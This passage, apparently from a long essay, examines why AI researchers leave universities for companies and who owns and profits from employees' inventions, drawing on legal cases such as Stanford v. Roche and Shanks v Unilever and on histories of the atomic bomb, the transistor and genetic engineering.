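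The jobs people took suggest that money mattered to many of them. Baviskar and colleagues' data include a group of 1,259 people whose careers centred on professional services, and nearly 15% of them worked in finance according to the latest records. Few banks or consulting firms train frontier models, so people are unlikely to join one for access to huge amounts of compute. SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation* also described the financial sector as a growing attraction for European AI graduates, alongside technology companies, and listed higher salaries and better access to data and equipment as separate reasons for leaving research.

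The cleanest test in this literature, though still inconclusive, comes from Miserocchi and colleagues. They studied about 18,000 people who submitted a paper for the first time to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected papers and referees' reports. Acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline. In 2014, another big conference sent papers to a second set of reviewers, who rejected 60% of the papers the first set had accepted. The economists compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years.

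Acceptance presumably did not make authors want money or compute more, but it gave employers better evidence of their ability, so companies' demand for proven researchers must explain part of the movement. A job offer includes both the salary and the chips, however, so the effects of pay and compute are hard to separate. Acceptance also moved male students towards the big companies but female students towards tenure-track university jobs. Pay and compute alone would not explain that difference unless companies made women worse offers.

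A good way to test whether compute draws researchers to companies would be to give some university groups much more of it without raising their pay, then see whether fewer people left. Public computing programmes could provide such a test if governments published who received access and where those people later worked. For now, the evidence that pay draws AI researchers in general to companies is stronger than the evidence that compute does. Compute may matter more for the few who want to train the largest models, since a university could pay them well and still not have enough compute for them to do it.

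### What universities lose

Schneier and Sanders argued that the losses threaten curiosity-driven research and independent criticism, which universities provide and companies do not. An economist at a company can still be curious, but is badly placed to publish criticism of its main product. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a similar point about AI safety research, finding evidence that private dominance was already affecting what people study.

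*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) warned that if the best methods stay inside companies, universities will be unable to teach or improve them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cited studies finding that AI research, especially by companies, had concentrated on fewer tasks and methods. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* also warned of the usual dangers of monopoly, including less competition in research.

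Miserocchi and colleagues roughly estimate that if the people who joined the six companies had published as much as their tenure-track counterparts, there would be about 1,050 more AI papers and 1,980 more papers in other areas of computer science each year. The estimate doesn't measure how good those papers would have been, or whether the work these people did instead was worth more.

Companies also publish research, and more than 45% of papers at academic AI conferences now have at least one author from industry. Google, for example, published the design of the transformer, and its competitors built on it. Studies disagree about how researchers' work changes after they move to companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that it became less novel and less influential, while Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big companies produced more highly cited papers in AI but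 fewer in other areas. An earlier paper by Jurowetzki's group found that citations rose only for a time after a move, which might explain the difference.

Publishing by companies eases worries about open science more than worries about criticism, because a company can release a new method and keep quiet about a fault in its own model. Outsiders can look for faults, and in 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition worked worse for some groups. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used this example to argue that such work depends on access to the systems or the resources to build comparable ones. The example also shows that company employees can criticize commercial products, at least when these include other companies' products.

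Universities also still train the researchers whom companies hire, and Akcigit and colleagues noted that universities remain a source of peer review, independent tests and alternative jobs. Growing staff numbers support this argument. But universities need professors to train students, and Miserocchi and colleagues cited research that found students founded fewer start-ups after companies hired away their AI professors. Even a steady supply of graduates does not give universities any say over what companies do with them.

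Some researchers return to universities. About 30% of AI researchers who left for industry were no longer there within five years. Returning is often difficult because academic careers depend heavily on publication records, as SwissCore noted, and the researchers in the census study who left had published about 65% less. Others never fully leave. Fei-Fei Li, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of AI researchers at universities had a second job outside academia, up from 9.9% in the previous period, and the census data miss most consulting. These second jobs keep experts in the classroom, but they also mean that some of the industry's potential critics earn income from it.

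Schneier and Sanders suggested that universities attract researchers with intellectual freedom and public purpose rather than salary. They cited evidence that industry research jobs allowing publication can attract people for about 20% less pay than jobs forbidding it. But a 20% discount would close little of the pay gap for the best-paid researchers, who earn about five times as much in industry. Schneier and Sanders's example of public AI is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities built with the country's national supercomputing centre. Its designers did not try to compete at the frontier, so a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models would still need a job at a company.

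## Who owns an employee's invention and who gets its value

A researcher who joins a company usually signs a contract that gives the company her future inventions. P2, the premise that companies own the results, depends mainly on these contracts. In the United States, a job alone does not normally give an employer the rights to what an employee invents.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), usually called *Stanford v. Roche*. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. He wanted to measure the amount of HIV in patients' blood using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. His supervisor arranged for him to learn it at Cetus, the small Californian company that had developed it. Before Cetus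 let him in, Holodniy signed another form, stating that he did "hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access.

Holodniy and Cetus employees worked out the test there over the next nine months. Stanford later patented it, while the drug company Roche bought Cetus's PCR business and sold test kits around the world. Stanford sued Roche and lost because of the wording of the two forms. In Stanford's form, Holodniy agreed to assign his inventions, which was only a promise to hand them over later. Cetus's form said "hereby assign", which transferred them without any further step. The appeals court therefore held that Cetus already had Holodniy's rights when he signed them over to Stanford. This made Roche a co-owner, so Stanford could not sue it for using the patents.

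The Supreme Court did not review that reading of the forms. Seven of the nine justices rejected Stanford's other argument, that a 1980 law on federally funded research gave the university the invention automatically. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that nobody thinks an autoworker owns the car he builds, but patent law "has always been different" because an invention belongs to its inventor until she transfers it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that one researcher's separate agreement should be able to end a university's rights in work the public had paid for.

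Without a written assignment, American courts ask what the employer hired the person to do. In *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court held that someone hired to make a particular invention must hand over the patent, since the employer paid for that invention. An employee with more general duties keeps the patent. If she used the employer's time and materials, the employer gets only a shop right, which lets it use the invention for free but not stop others from using it.

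The 1933 case involved two government scientists, Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell, whose group worked on aircraft radio. Out of curiosity, they worked out how to run a home radio from household electricity instead of batteries. They did this in the government's laboratory, partly in working hours, and their chief let them perfect it there. The government still got only a shop right, because nobody had assigned the scientists that problem.

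Most researchers at a frontier AI company would lose a similar case, since the company hires them to improve its models. Their contracts usually assign such inventions to the company anyway. California, where several of these companies are based, bars employers from claiming inventions that staff make entirely on their own time and without company equipment or secrets. But the law does not protect inventions related to the employer's business, so it would do little for a researcher who spends her weekends developing a better way to train AI models.

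### Countries where inventors can claim more money

British law gives the employer the invention from the start if making it was part of the employee's job. The inventor can ask for compensation, but only if the patent has been of "outstanding benefit" to the employer. Ian Shanks, who worked for a research subsidiary of the consumer goods company Unilever from 1982 to 1986, invented a way of testing blood glucose. The subsidiary transferred the rights to its parent for £100, and Unilever made about £24.3 million from the patents.

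Shanks applied for compensation in 2006. In 2013 a hearing officer at the patent office turned him down because £24.3 million was not outstanding for a company of Unilever's size. Two higher courts also refused him payment. In *Shanks v Unilever Plc and others* (2019), the UK Supreme Court decided that the hearing officer should have compared Shanks's patents mainly with others from the same research subsidiary, not with Unilever's total sales and profits. Under the hearing officer's approach, the larger the employer, the harder it would be for its inventors to win.

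The court accepted that 5% was a fair share, or about £1.2 million. Because Unilever had received the money years earlier, the judges adjusted for inflation at an average of 2.8% a year, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Shanks v Unilever* explains. Shanks received £2 million, 33 years after leaving the job. *A big day for employee-inventors* (2019), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that his was only the second successful claim of its kind in the UK.

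Japan's best-known case involved much larger sums. Shuji Nakamura developed the blue light-emitting diode (LED) at Nichia, a medium-sized chemical company. Time's *Milestones* put his original bonus at $200. Japanese law at the time let a company take over an employee's patent but entitled the employee to "reasonable remuneration", based on the company's profit from the invention and how much the company had contributed to it. Nakamura sued in 2001. The Tokyo District Court ruled that Nichia owned the patent, then considered how much it owed him.

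In January 2004, the court estimated Nichia's gain from the patent at ¥120.8 billion, according to the Japan Times' *Creator of blue LED wins 20 billion yen patent payout* (2004). It credited Nakamura with half of the invention, or ¥60.4 billion, but awarded him ¥20 billion because that was all he had claimed. According to LEDs Magazine's *Nichia settles patent dispute with former researcher*, Nichia argued on appeal that the court had overstated his role in a large team's work, and that neither Nichia nor its main rivals used the patented method in production.

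The Tokyo High Court pressed both sides to settle, and in January 2005 they agreed on ¥608 million plus interest, about ¥844 million in total, for all of Nakamura's inventions at Nichia, including this patent. He told reporters that the judges had barely read his documents and had forced him to accept, according to the Japan Times' *Inventor of blue LED angry with settlement* (2005).

In *New trend in the employee's invention compensation*, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court explains why the sum fell so far. The Tokyo High Court credited Nakamura with 5% of the invention instead of 50%, because the company had risked its money and he had not. It also made a lower estimate of Nichia's profit, assuming that half of Nichia's sales depended on the patent and applying a royalty rate of 7 or 10% to that half. On sales of ¥100 billion, a 10% rate would give a profit of ¥5 billion, and Nakamura's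 5% would be ¥250 million. The estimate for later years was smaller still, because in 2002 Nichia had exchanged free licences with its only two rivals.

The change from 50% to 5% would by itself reduce any award to a tenth. The ¥608 million settlement is about a hundredth of ¥60.4 billion, so the lower profit estimate must account for roughly another factor of ten. Part of that second reduction came from Nichia's decision to license the patent without charge, in which Nakamura had no say.

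The High Court's argument about risk is reasonable for employees who are paid whether or not their research works. It fits less well when employees have accepted lower pay in return for shares that may become worthless. Japanese courts nevertheless later used 5% more often than any other figure. Since 2016, Japanese companies have been able to own employees' inventions from the start if their rules provide for it, though inventors can still claim a reasonable benefit.

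Laws like these change P2 very little, because the company still owns the patent and decides what to do with it. But they show that owning a patent doesn't necessarily determine who gets the money from it.

### A $10,000 bonus and a $300 million sale

Kary Mullis, the chemist who thought of PCR, worked in a country with no such right to extra payment. His main job at Cetus was making short pieces of DNA for other scientists. By his own account, the idea came to him on a night drive in April 1983. PCR heats DNA to separate its two strands, then uses each strand as a template for a new copy. Each cycle doubles the amount of DNA, so thirty cycles turn one molecule into about a billion.

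Cetus paid Mullis a $10,000 bonus for inventing PCR. According to *The eccentric scientist behind the 'gold standard' COVID-19 test* (Kossakovski, 2021), it was the largest bonus the company had given a scientist for an invention. In 1991, after Mullis had left, Cetus sold the PCR rights to Roche for $300 million. It would also receive royalties, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cetus/Chiron Merger Can Proceed*. At the 5% that Shanks received, Mullis's share of the $300 million would have been $15 million.

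But Mullis didn't produce everything that Roche bought. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, describe how his first experiments failed and colleagues ignored his results at a company meeting in June 1984. Cetus's managers considered firing him, but gave him a year to work only on PCR and assigned a larger team to it, which got reliable results that November. Other Cetus scientists later found an enzyme that survived the heat, as Mullis had suggested, and built a machine to run the cycles.

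The price also depended heavily on expected future earnings. In its last financial year before the sale, the PCR business made a profit of $6.3 million on revenue of $20.9 million, according to BioWorld, so Roche paid almost 48 times that year's profit. Fore and colleagues estimate that PCR eventually earned its owners about $2 billion in royalties.

If Mullis had never signed an assignment, he could have argued that Cetus had only a shop right, since he had the idea and saw his first positive result before the company assigned him to PCR full time. Instead, Cetus kept the rights and later sold them as a condition of its merger with the biotechnology company Chiron. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) reported that the deal closed after shareholders approved the merger.

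### Who should own an invention

In *The Management of Innovation* (1994), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole asked which arrangement between an inventor and a company would produce the most innovation. They assumed that the two cannot write a complete contract in advance, because nobody can specify an invention that doesn't exist yet or prove how hard someone worked on it. Each side's expected gain therefore depends on who will own the result, which affects how much each puts in.

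Suppose an invention would be worth $100 million to a company. Extra effort by the inventor would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points and cost her the equivalent of $2 million. Equipment would raise the chance by 40 points and cost the company $22 million. The net value is therefore $28 million for her effort and $18 million for the equipment.

If the company owns the invention, it doesn't have to pay the employee more than her salary to use it. The company buys the equipment, but she has no financial reason to make the extra effort. If she owns the invention, the company must buy a licence from her, and if they bargain as equals, each gets $50 million from a success. She makes the effort, because a 30% chance of $50 million is worth $15 million. The company doesn't buy the equipment, because it costs $22 million and the extra 40% chance of $50 million is worth only $20 million.

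| Who owns the invention | Chance of success | Company expects | Inventor expects, beyond her salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 40% | $18 million | $0 | $18 million |
| Inventor | 30% | $15 million | $13 million | $28 million |

The total is higher when the inventor owns the invention, because her contribution is worth more. But the company expects $3 million less, so it will give up ownership only if she pays it at least $3 million up front. She would gain from paying anything up to $13 million. If she has no savings and no bank will lend against an idea that will probably fail, the company keeps the invention.

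A company rarely lacks the money to buy ownership. If the inventor's effort added only 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the total would be $8 million under her ownership and still $18 million under the company's. The company should then own the invention, and it could afford to buy her out. A lack of money can therefore leave companies owning inventions that inventors should own, but it seldom leaves inventors owning what companies should own. Aghion and Tirole used this kind of reasoning to explain shop rights, the rule about people hired to invent, and "trailer clauses", which let a company claim what employees invent for a time after they leave.

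A company could keep the invention and still motivate the inventor by promising her a share of its value. In the example, a 10% share would be enough, because her effort would cost her $2 million and bring her an expected $3 million. The company would still buy the equipment, and the total would rise to $46 million. But both sides would have to trust a later estimate of the invention's value and of her contribution to it. In Nakamura's case, two courts applying the same law reached estimates of his contribution alone that differed tenfold. Paying staff in company shares, as frontier AI companies do, avoids the need for these estimates, but one person's invention may barely affect a large company's share price.

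The inventor could also get the $3 million from an investor, but she would have to give the investor part of the company or its profits, as Chen did in the earlier founder-scientist example.

### How companies, workers and customers share the value

Famous court cases are a poor guide to what ordinary inventors get. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (2018), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues measured what inventors earned in Finland by linking patent applications to income records from 1988 to 2012. They studied men born in 1961 or later who worked in the private sector, because they also had these men's intelligence-test scores from military service.

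The economists paired each person at an inventing company with a man who matched him on education, age, region, industry, company size and test score but had never invented anything or worked alongside an inventor. They then compared how the two men's pay changed between five years before the patent application and ten years after it.

Inventors earned about 5% more than their counterparts after the application, and were already earning about 4% more in the four years before it. White-collar co-workers gained about 2.1% and blue-collar workers about 2.3%. Entrepreneurs, defined in this study as people who owned at least half of the company where they worked, gained by far the most, almost 28%.

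Aghion and colleagues calculated each group's share of the total increase in pay by multiplying its percentage gain by its usual pay and its size. Entrepreneurs got 44.6%, blue-collar workers 25.7%, white-collar workers 21.8% and inventors 7.9%. Inventors got a small share because there were few of them, although each one's percentage raise was more than twice a co-worker's. The split is similar in a hypothetical company with one owner and one inventor who each earn €60,000, ten white-collar workers on €40,000 and fourteen blue-collar workers on €30,000. The owner's pay would rise by €16,800, the inventor's by €3,000, the white-collar workers' by €8,400 in total and the blue-collar workers' by €9,660 in total, so the owner would get 44% of the increase and the inventor 8%.

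The 44.6% is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the entrepreneurs' gain, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from about 10% to 46%. When the economists left out companies with missing staff numbers, most of them small, the gain fell to 13% and was no longer statistically significant. The calculation also divides up only the rise in pay, leaving out profits a company kept and any increase in the value of its shares, which is how the outside shareholders of a company like Alphabet would benefit.

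*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used American tax records to compare profits and pay at companies whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with those at companies whose applications it initially rejected. When the office allowed a valuable patent, workers as a group, not only the inventors, received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of profit and pay combined. People who had been at the company since the year it applied received about twice that share. The gains went mainly to men and to the better-paid half of the staff, whom the economists thought companies would find hardest to replace.

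William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices, as competitors copied or improved on the innovations.

| Study | What the study divides up | Who gets the share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
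| Aghion and colleagues | The rise in pay at a Finnish company after a patent application | Inventors | About 8% |
| Kline and colleagues | The extra profit and pay at an American company from a valuable patent | All workers | About 30% |
| Nordhaus | The total value of new technology to American society | Innovators, mainly companies | About 2.2% |

Multiplying these figures would be a mistake because the Finnish total includes owners' pay, the American figure covers only companies seeking valuable patents, and Nordhaus's is an average for most of the economy. For an innovation worth $1 billion to society, the result would be about $530,000 for the inventors, but a particular inventor could get far more or nothing.

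A company that keeps only a few per cent of an invention's value can still decide who uses it and at what price. Cetus and Roche set strict licence terms for PCR, yet Fore and colleagues found that the method spread about as fast as comparable unpatented ones. The owners licensed it widely and mostly chose not to sue academic researchers.

### What an AI researcher takes to the next job

Patents matter less to frontier AI companies than they did to Cetus. The AI companies' main assets are model weights, code, data and trade secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it.

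Code is the easiest case for P2. US copyright law treats an employer as the author of what staff write as part of their job, even if they never assign their rights. The lawyer Joshua Simmons has traced how copyright law moved to this rule during the nineteenth century from one that favoured employees, while patent law did not make the same change. In effect, a programmer, like the autoworker in *Stanford v. Roche*, does not own what they make at work.

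It is less clear whether copyright covers weights, because a training program sets them and copyright protects human authorship. Companies instead rely on contracts and secrecy, and keep the weights on computers they control. No employee could memorise the weights, since reading out 100 billion of them at one a second would take more than 3,000 years. Training data are also far too large to memorise, but a researcher may well know which sources helped most and how the company cleaned the data.

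Trade secrets are the company asset that a departing employee can most easily take in memory. At an AI company, they include the mixture of data, the order of the training steps, the settings that kept a long training run stable, and the ideas that failed. Suppose a company tested ten methods at $2 million each and only one worked. A former employee who remembers which one could save a new employer up to $18 million without taking any files. American law forbids her to use a former employer's trade secrets, even from memory, but lets her use the general skill and knowledge she gained there. Courts decide case by case which knowledge falls into each category, and her old employer may struggle to prove what she used. She can take the new job in the meantime unless a valid non-compete clause stops her.

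Cetus faced a simpler version of this problem with PCR. Mullis once suggested keeping the method secret and selling tubes of ready-mixed ingredients, but other laboratories could have analysed the mixture, and he was also talking about PCR to people outside Cetus. Managers decided to patent first and publish afterwards. Customers of an AI company that sells answers over the internet receive only the answers, so the company can keep its training method secret from them more easily than from former staff.

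A trade secret is also a weaker kind of ownership than a patent. A company that keeps a training method secret can't stop others from using it if they work it out themselves or someone legitimately publishes it, whereas a patent holder can stop even a rival who invents the same thing independently. P2 is therefore strongest for a particular trained model and its code, and weaker for the knowledge of how to build the next one. Roche got people as well as patents when it bought PCR, because Mullis's former manager, Thomas White, brought more than a hundred Cetus scientists with him.

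Aghion and Tirole's reasoning leads to different conclusions for a trained model and for the knowledge behind it. A large training run depends mostly on the company's chips and money, like the $22 million of equipment in the example but on a far larger scale, so it makes sense for the company to own the model. A researcher who thinks of a better training method and tests it on a few chips may contribute more to the method than the company does, but she would still need a great deal of money and compute to turn it into a frontier model.

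## Who controlled four earlier technologies

The studies so far test the five premises one at a time. The history of a single technology can show all of them working together over decades. Four well-documented examples are the atomic bomb, the transistor, genetic engineering and the World Wide Web. For each, the questions are who employed the scientists, who got rich, who owned the technology and who decided how to use it.

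### The atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb formally worked for universities. The University of Chicago employed those who built the first nuclear reactor, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The US government paid for all of this work through the Manhattan Project. Geiger describes the wartime contracts as "no-loss and no-gain", meaning universities recovered their costs and some overheads but made no profit. According to Pelfrey (2018), the University of California's president intended the university's weapons work to end with the war, but it became more or less permanent.

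Large companies built and ran the factories for the atomic bomb. DuPont built the $350 million plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so it refused to profit from Hanford. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's document service, DuPont took a fee of one dollar and left all patent rights to the government. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it later accepted the same fee for the hydrogen bomb plant.

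The government wanted the patents partly because officials worried that scientists who owned them might try to control how others used their inventions, according to WVIA (2008), an American public broadcaster. *Patenting the bomb* (2008), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes a secret attempt to acquire a monopoly on patents in the whole field.

*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes how the government acquired Enrico Fermi's inventions. Los Alamos had its own patent office, which told staff to record their discoveries in workbooks and made people who left declare that they had no unrecorded inventions. Of the roughly 500 patent cases the office handled, eighteen came from Fermi's inventions, which went to the government for a symbolic dollar. Companies often got better terms, since some contracts let them keep a licence for uses outside atomic energy.

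Fermi also had an older patent, based on a discovery he and his colleagues made in Rome in 1934. They found that slowing neutrons makes them more likely to react with atoms, and the first reactor relied on this. The government used the method during the war and promised to pay later. In October 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, agreed to a payment of about $900,000.

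The claim then passed to the new Atomic Energy Commission. Its lawyer denied that the method was essential, and argued that Fermi could not claim because he sat on the commission's advisory committee. In August 1950 the inventors' business agent sued for $10 million to put pressure on the commission. Less than a month later one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union, which badly weakened the others' position. In 1953 they accepted $300,000. Each received about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, who got nothing. Two physicists who gave their patents to the British atomic programme did better. They received more than double their previous salaries and a promise of 14% of any profits.

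The bomb's inventors therefore lacked the shares that P3 requires to align their interests with an owner's. Many had a different reason to work on it. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, explained that they had hurried because they feared Germany would build the weapon first. They wrote to the government in June 1945, the month after Germany surrendered, about what should happen next.

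The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement was impossible and an arms race certain, the report argued, the United States should delay the start of the race to build up a longer lead, because a demonstration or an attack would show every other country that the bomb worked. The report estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

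The scientists wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the decision and not leave it to "military tacticians alone". They did not ask to make it themselves. A military censor rewrote the quoted phrase. According to Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, officials also required eight changes before the report's publication in 1946.

Four senior scientists had more direct access to policymakers. Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, formed the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on using the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the panel as the connection between the scientists and the policymakers. In June the panel reported that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and that it had no special competence in political and military questions.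 On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb. Because the scientists had disagreed among themselves, the government did not have to overrule all of them.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, tried again in July. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him, from the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and research assistants. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the original petition, found two later official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the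 date they left the project. He concluded that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but remains an inference.

After the war, scientists lobbied hard against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and helped defeat it. They won civilian control, but not control by scientists. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President chose with the Senate's approval. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Companies could run these plants but not own them. The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear weapons or their fuel, in return for compensation. Scientists got a nine-member advisory committee, whose members received $50 a day. The Act did not specify who could order an attack,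 but the military could not use the weapons without the President's authority, according to Wellerstein's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2018).

In October 1949 the advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered work to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance to see secret documents. After a hearing the following spring, a three-member board recommended by two votes to one against restoring it. In June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four votes to one (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

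The majority of the Atomic Energy Commission based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations. Its best evidence was his admission that in 1943 he had lied to a military intelligence officer about a Soviet attempt to get information from him. He had also stayed friends with the man who approached him. The majority said it gave no weight to his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. But two members of the hearing board had cited his conduct on that subject, and one of the majority's six examples of dishonesty came from the same dispute. In that example, Oppenheimer had called his committee "surprisingly unanimous", although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him that Seaborg could not conclude the country should hold back.

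Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth*, considered Oppenheimer loyal and not a security risk. Smyth was a physicist, so scientists could join the commission, but he had only one of its five votes. The government ended Oppenheimer's influence by denying him clearance, so he could no longer advise on weapons. He kept his job and pay as head of a research institute in Princeton. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

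Galbraith thought Fermi and a few colleagues could have stopped the project early on, and perhaps they could have, but by 1945 the government had the factories, the patents and the bombs. P1, P2 and P4 fit this case fairly well if we substitute the government for the company. P3 and P5 do not fit, and DuPont's shareholders had no control over the project.

### The transistor

The early history of the transistor, a tiny electrical switch and amplifier, fits P1 and P2 almost perfectly. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first one in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Their manager, William Shockley, worked out a more practical design within weeks. All three were salaried employees, and the company owned the patents. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1956 but received none of the royalties.

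In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T for breaking competition law, seeking to separate it from its equipment maker, Western Electric. During the case, Bell began licensing the transistor widely, and from 1952 other manufacturers could learn how to make one for a $25,000 advance on royalties. Texas Instruments and the Japanese company that became Sony both bought licences and put transistors into radios.

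The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free to almost any American company, and later patents at reasonable rates. The decree also kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telephones and government work, so it could not become a commercial computer maker. In this case P2 held, but owning the technology did not give AT&T control of it, because the company could not refuse to license its patents and the decree barred it from many of their most profitable uses.

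Shockley left Bell in 1955 to make transistors out of silicon. He had no money for a factory, so Arnold Beckman, the head of Beckman Instruments, paid for a laboratory in California. Beckman's company owned the laboratory, so Shockley was still an employee. He hired brilliant young researchers but managed them badly, and several asked Beckman to replace him. Beckman kept him, and in September 1957 eight of the researchers resigned.

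Arthur Rock, a young banker in New York, helped them look for a company to support them. Dozens refused before Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a maker of aerial cameras, agreed. Each of the eight bought 100 shares in the new Fairchild Semiconductor for $500. Rock's firm received 225, and the company set aside another 300 for future staff. Fairchild Camera lent about $1.4 million. In return it got the voting rights on the founders' shares and an option to buy the whole company for $3 million, or $5 million if it waited more than three years.

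The eight therefore owned about 78% of the issued shares but could not outvote their backer. The fixed price also limited what they could earn. If the company had become worth $20 million in its second year, Fairchild Camera could still have bought it for $3 million and kept the other $17 million. The eight had given up control but kept most of the economic rights, the reverse of what Chen did in the earlier example.

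Fairchild Camera used its option in 1959. Each founder's stake would have brought about $293,000 if none of the 300 reserved shares had gone to staff, or about $226,000 if all of them had. Both amounts are at least 450 times the $500 each founder had invested two years earlier. The founders were now employees of a company they did not control, which owned the inventions they had made there, including Jean Hoerni's planar process, a way of making reliable transistors in large numbers, and Robert Noyce's patent on the integrated circuit, which put several components on one piece of silicon.

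Owning these patents did not stop the eight from leaving, and all of them had left by the end of the 1960s. Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, each with about $250,000 of his own money, and ran it in turn. The eight couldn't overrule Beckman or Fairchild Camera, but they could take what they knew somewhere else. Leaving was a good option because a small group could start a semiconductor company for a few million dollars. Shockley's laboratory never recovered from losing them, and Beckman sold it in 1960.

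### Genetic engineering

Scientists had the most control over their work in the early years of genetic engineering. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, put foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them as they multiplied. Other biologists worried that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as adding genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

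About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to let most experiments restart under safety measures that depended on the risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules for the scientists it funded.

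Asilomar is good evidence against P4, since scientists with no legal power stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt. But they had unusual advantages: few laboratories could do the experiments, most of the researchers worked at universities, nobody yet had a product to sell, and a single funder, the NIH, could enforce what they agreed. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have seen the meeting as a way of avoiding stricter laws, and the scientists certainly preferred to write their own rules. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them.

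By then Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method. An administrator, Niels Reimers, had to persuade Cohen to agree, because Cohen thought the invention rested on too many other people's work. The universities owned the patents and offered licences to any company, initially for $10,000 plus $10,000 a year and royalties on products. They had little say in what the companies made with the method. By the time the patents expired, hundreds of companies had signed and the universities had collected about $255 million.

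Boyer became rich another way, by co-founding a company while remaining a professor. In 1976 he and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, each put in $500 to start Genentech. Its first large investor was the firm Swanson had just left, which Eugene Kleiner, one of the eight from Fairchild, had co-founded. Genentech's scientists soon got bacteria to make human insulin, which the drug company Eli Lilly sold.

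In October 1980 Genentech offered shares to the public at $35. They rose above $80 within an hour and ended the day at about $71, which made Boyer's stake worth roughly $66 million. Cohen was just as important to the original method but took no part in Genentech. Mullis later got only his $10,000 bonus for PCR, so owning shares affected Boyer's and Mullis's wealth far more than the value of their science did.

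Boyer was a founder-scientist for a time, but after the public offering he and Swanson each held only about an eighth of Genentech's shares. Drug trials were expensive, and in 1990 the company sold 60% of itself to Roche for $2.1 billion. Roche bought the rest in 2009 for about $47 billion. The founders lost control as the company grew, as Veblen and Galbraith would have expected. Even so, Arthur Levinson, a scientist, ran Genentech from 1995 until the 2009 purchase, while Roche held most of the shares. A majority owner can let scientists make the decisions and later take that power back.

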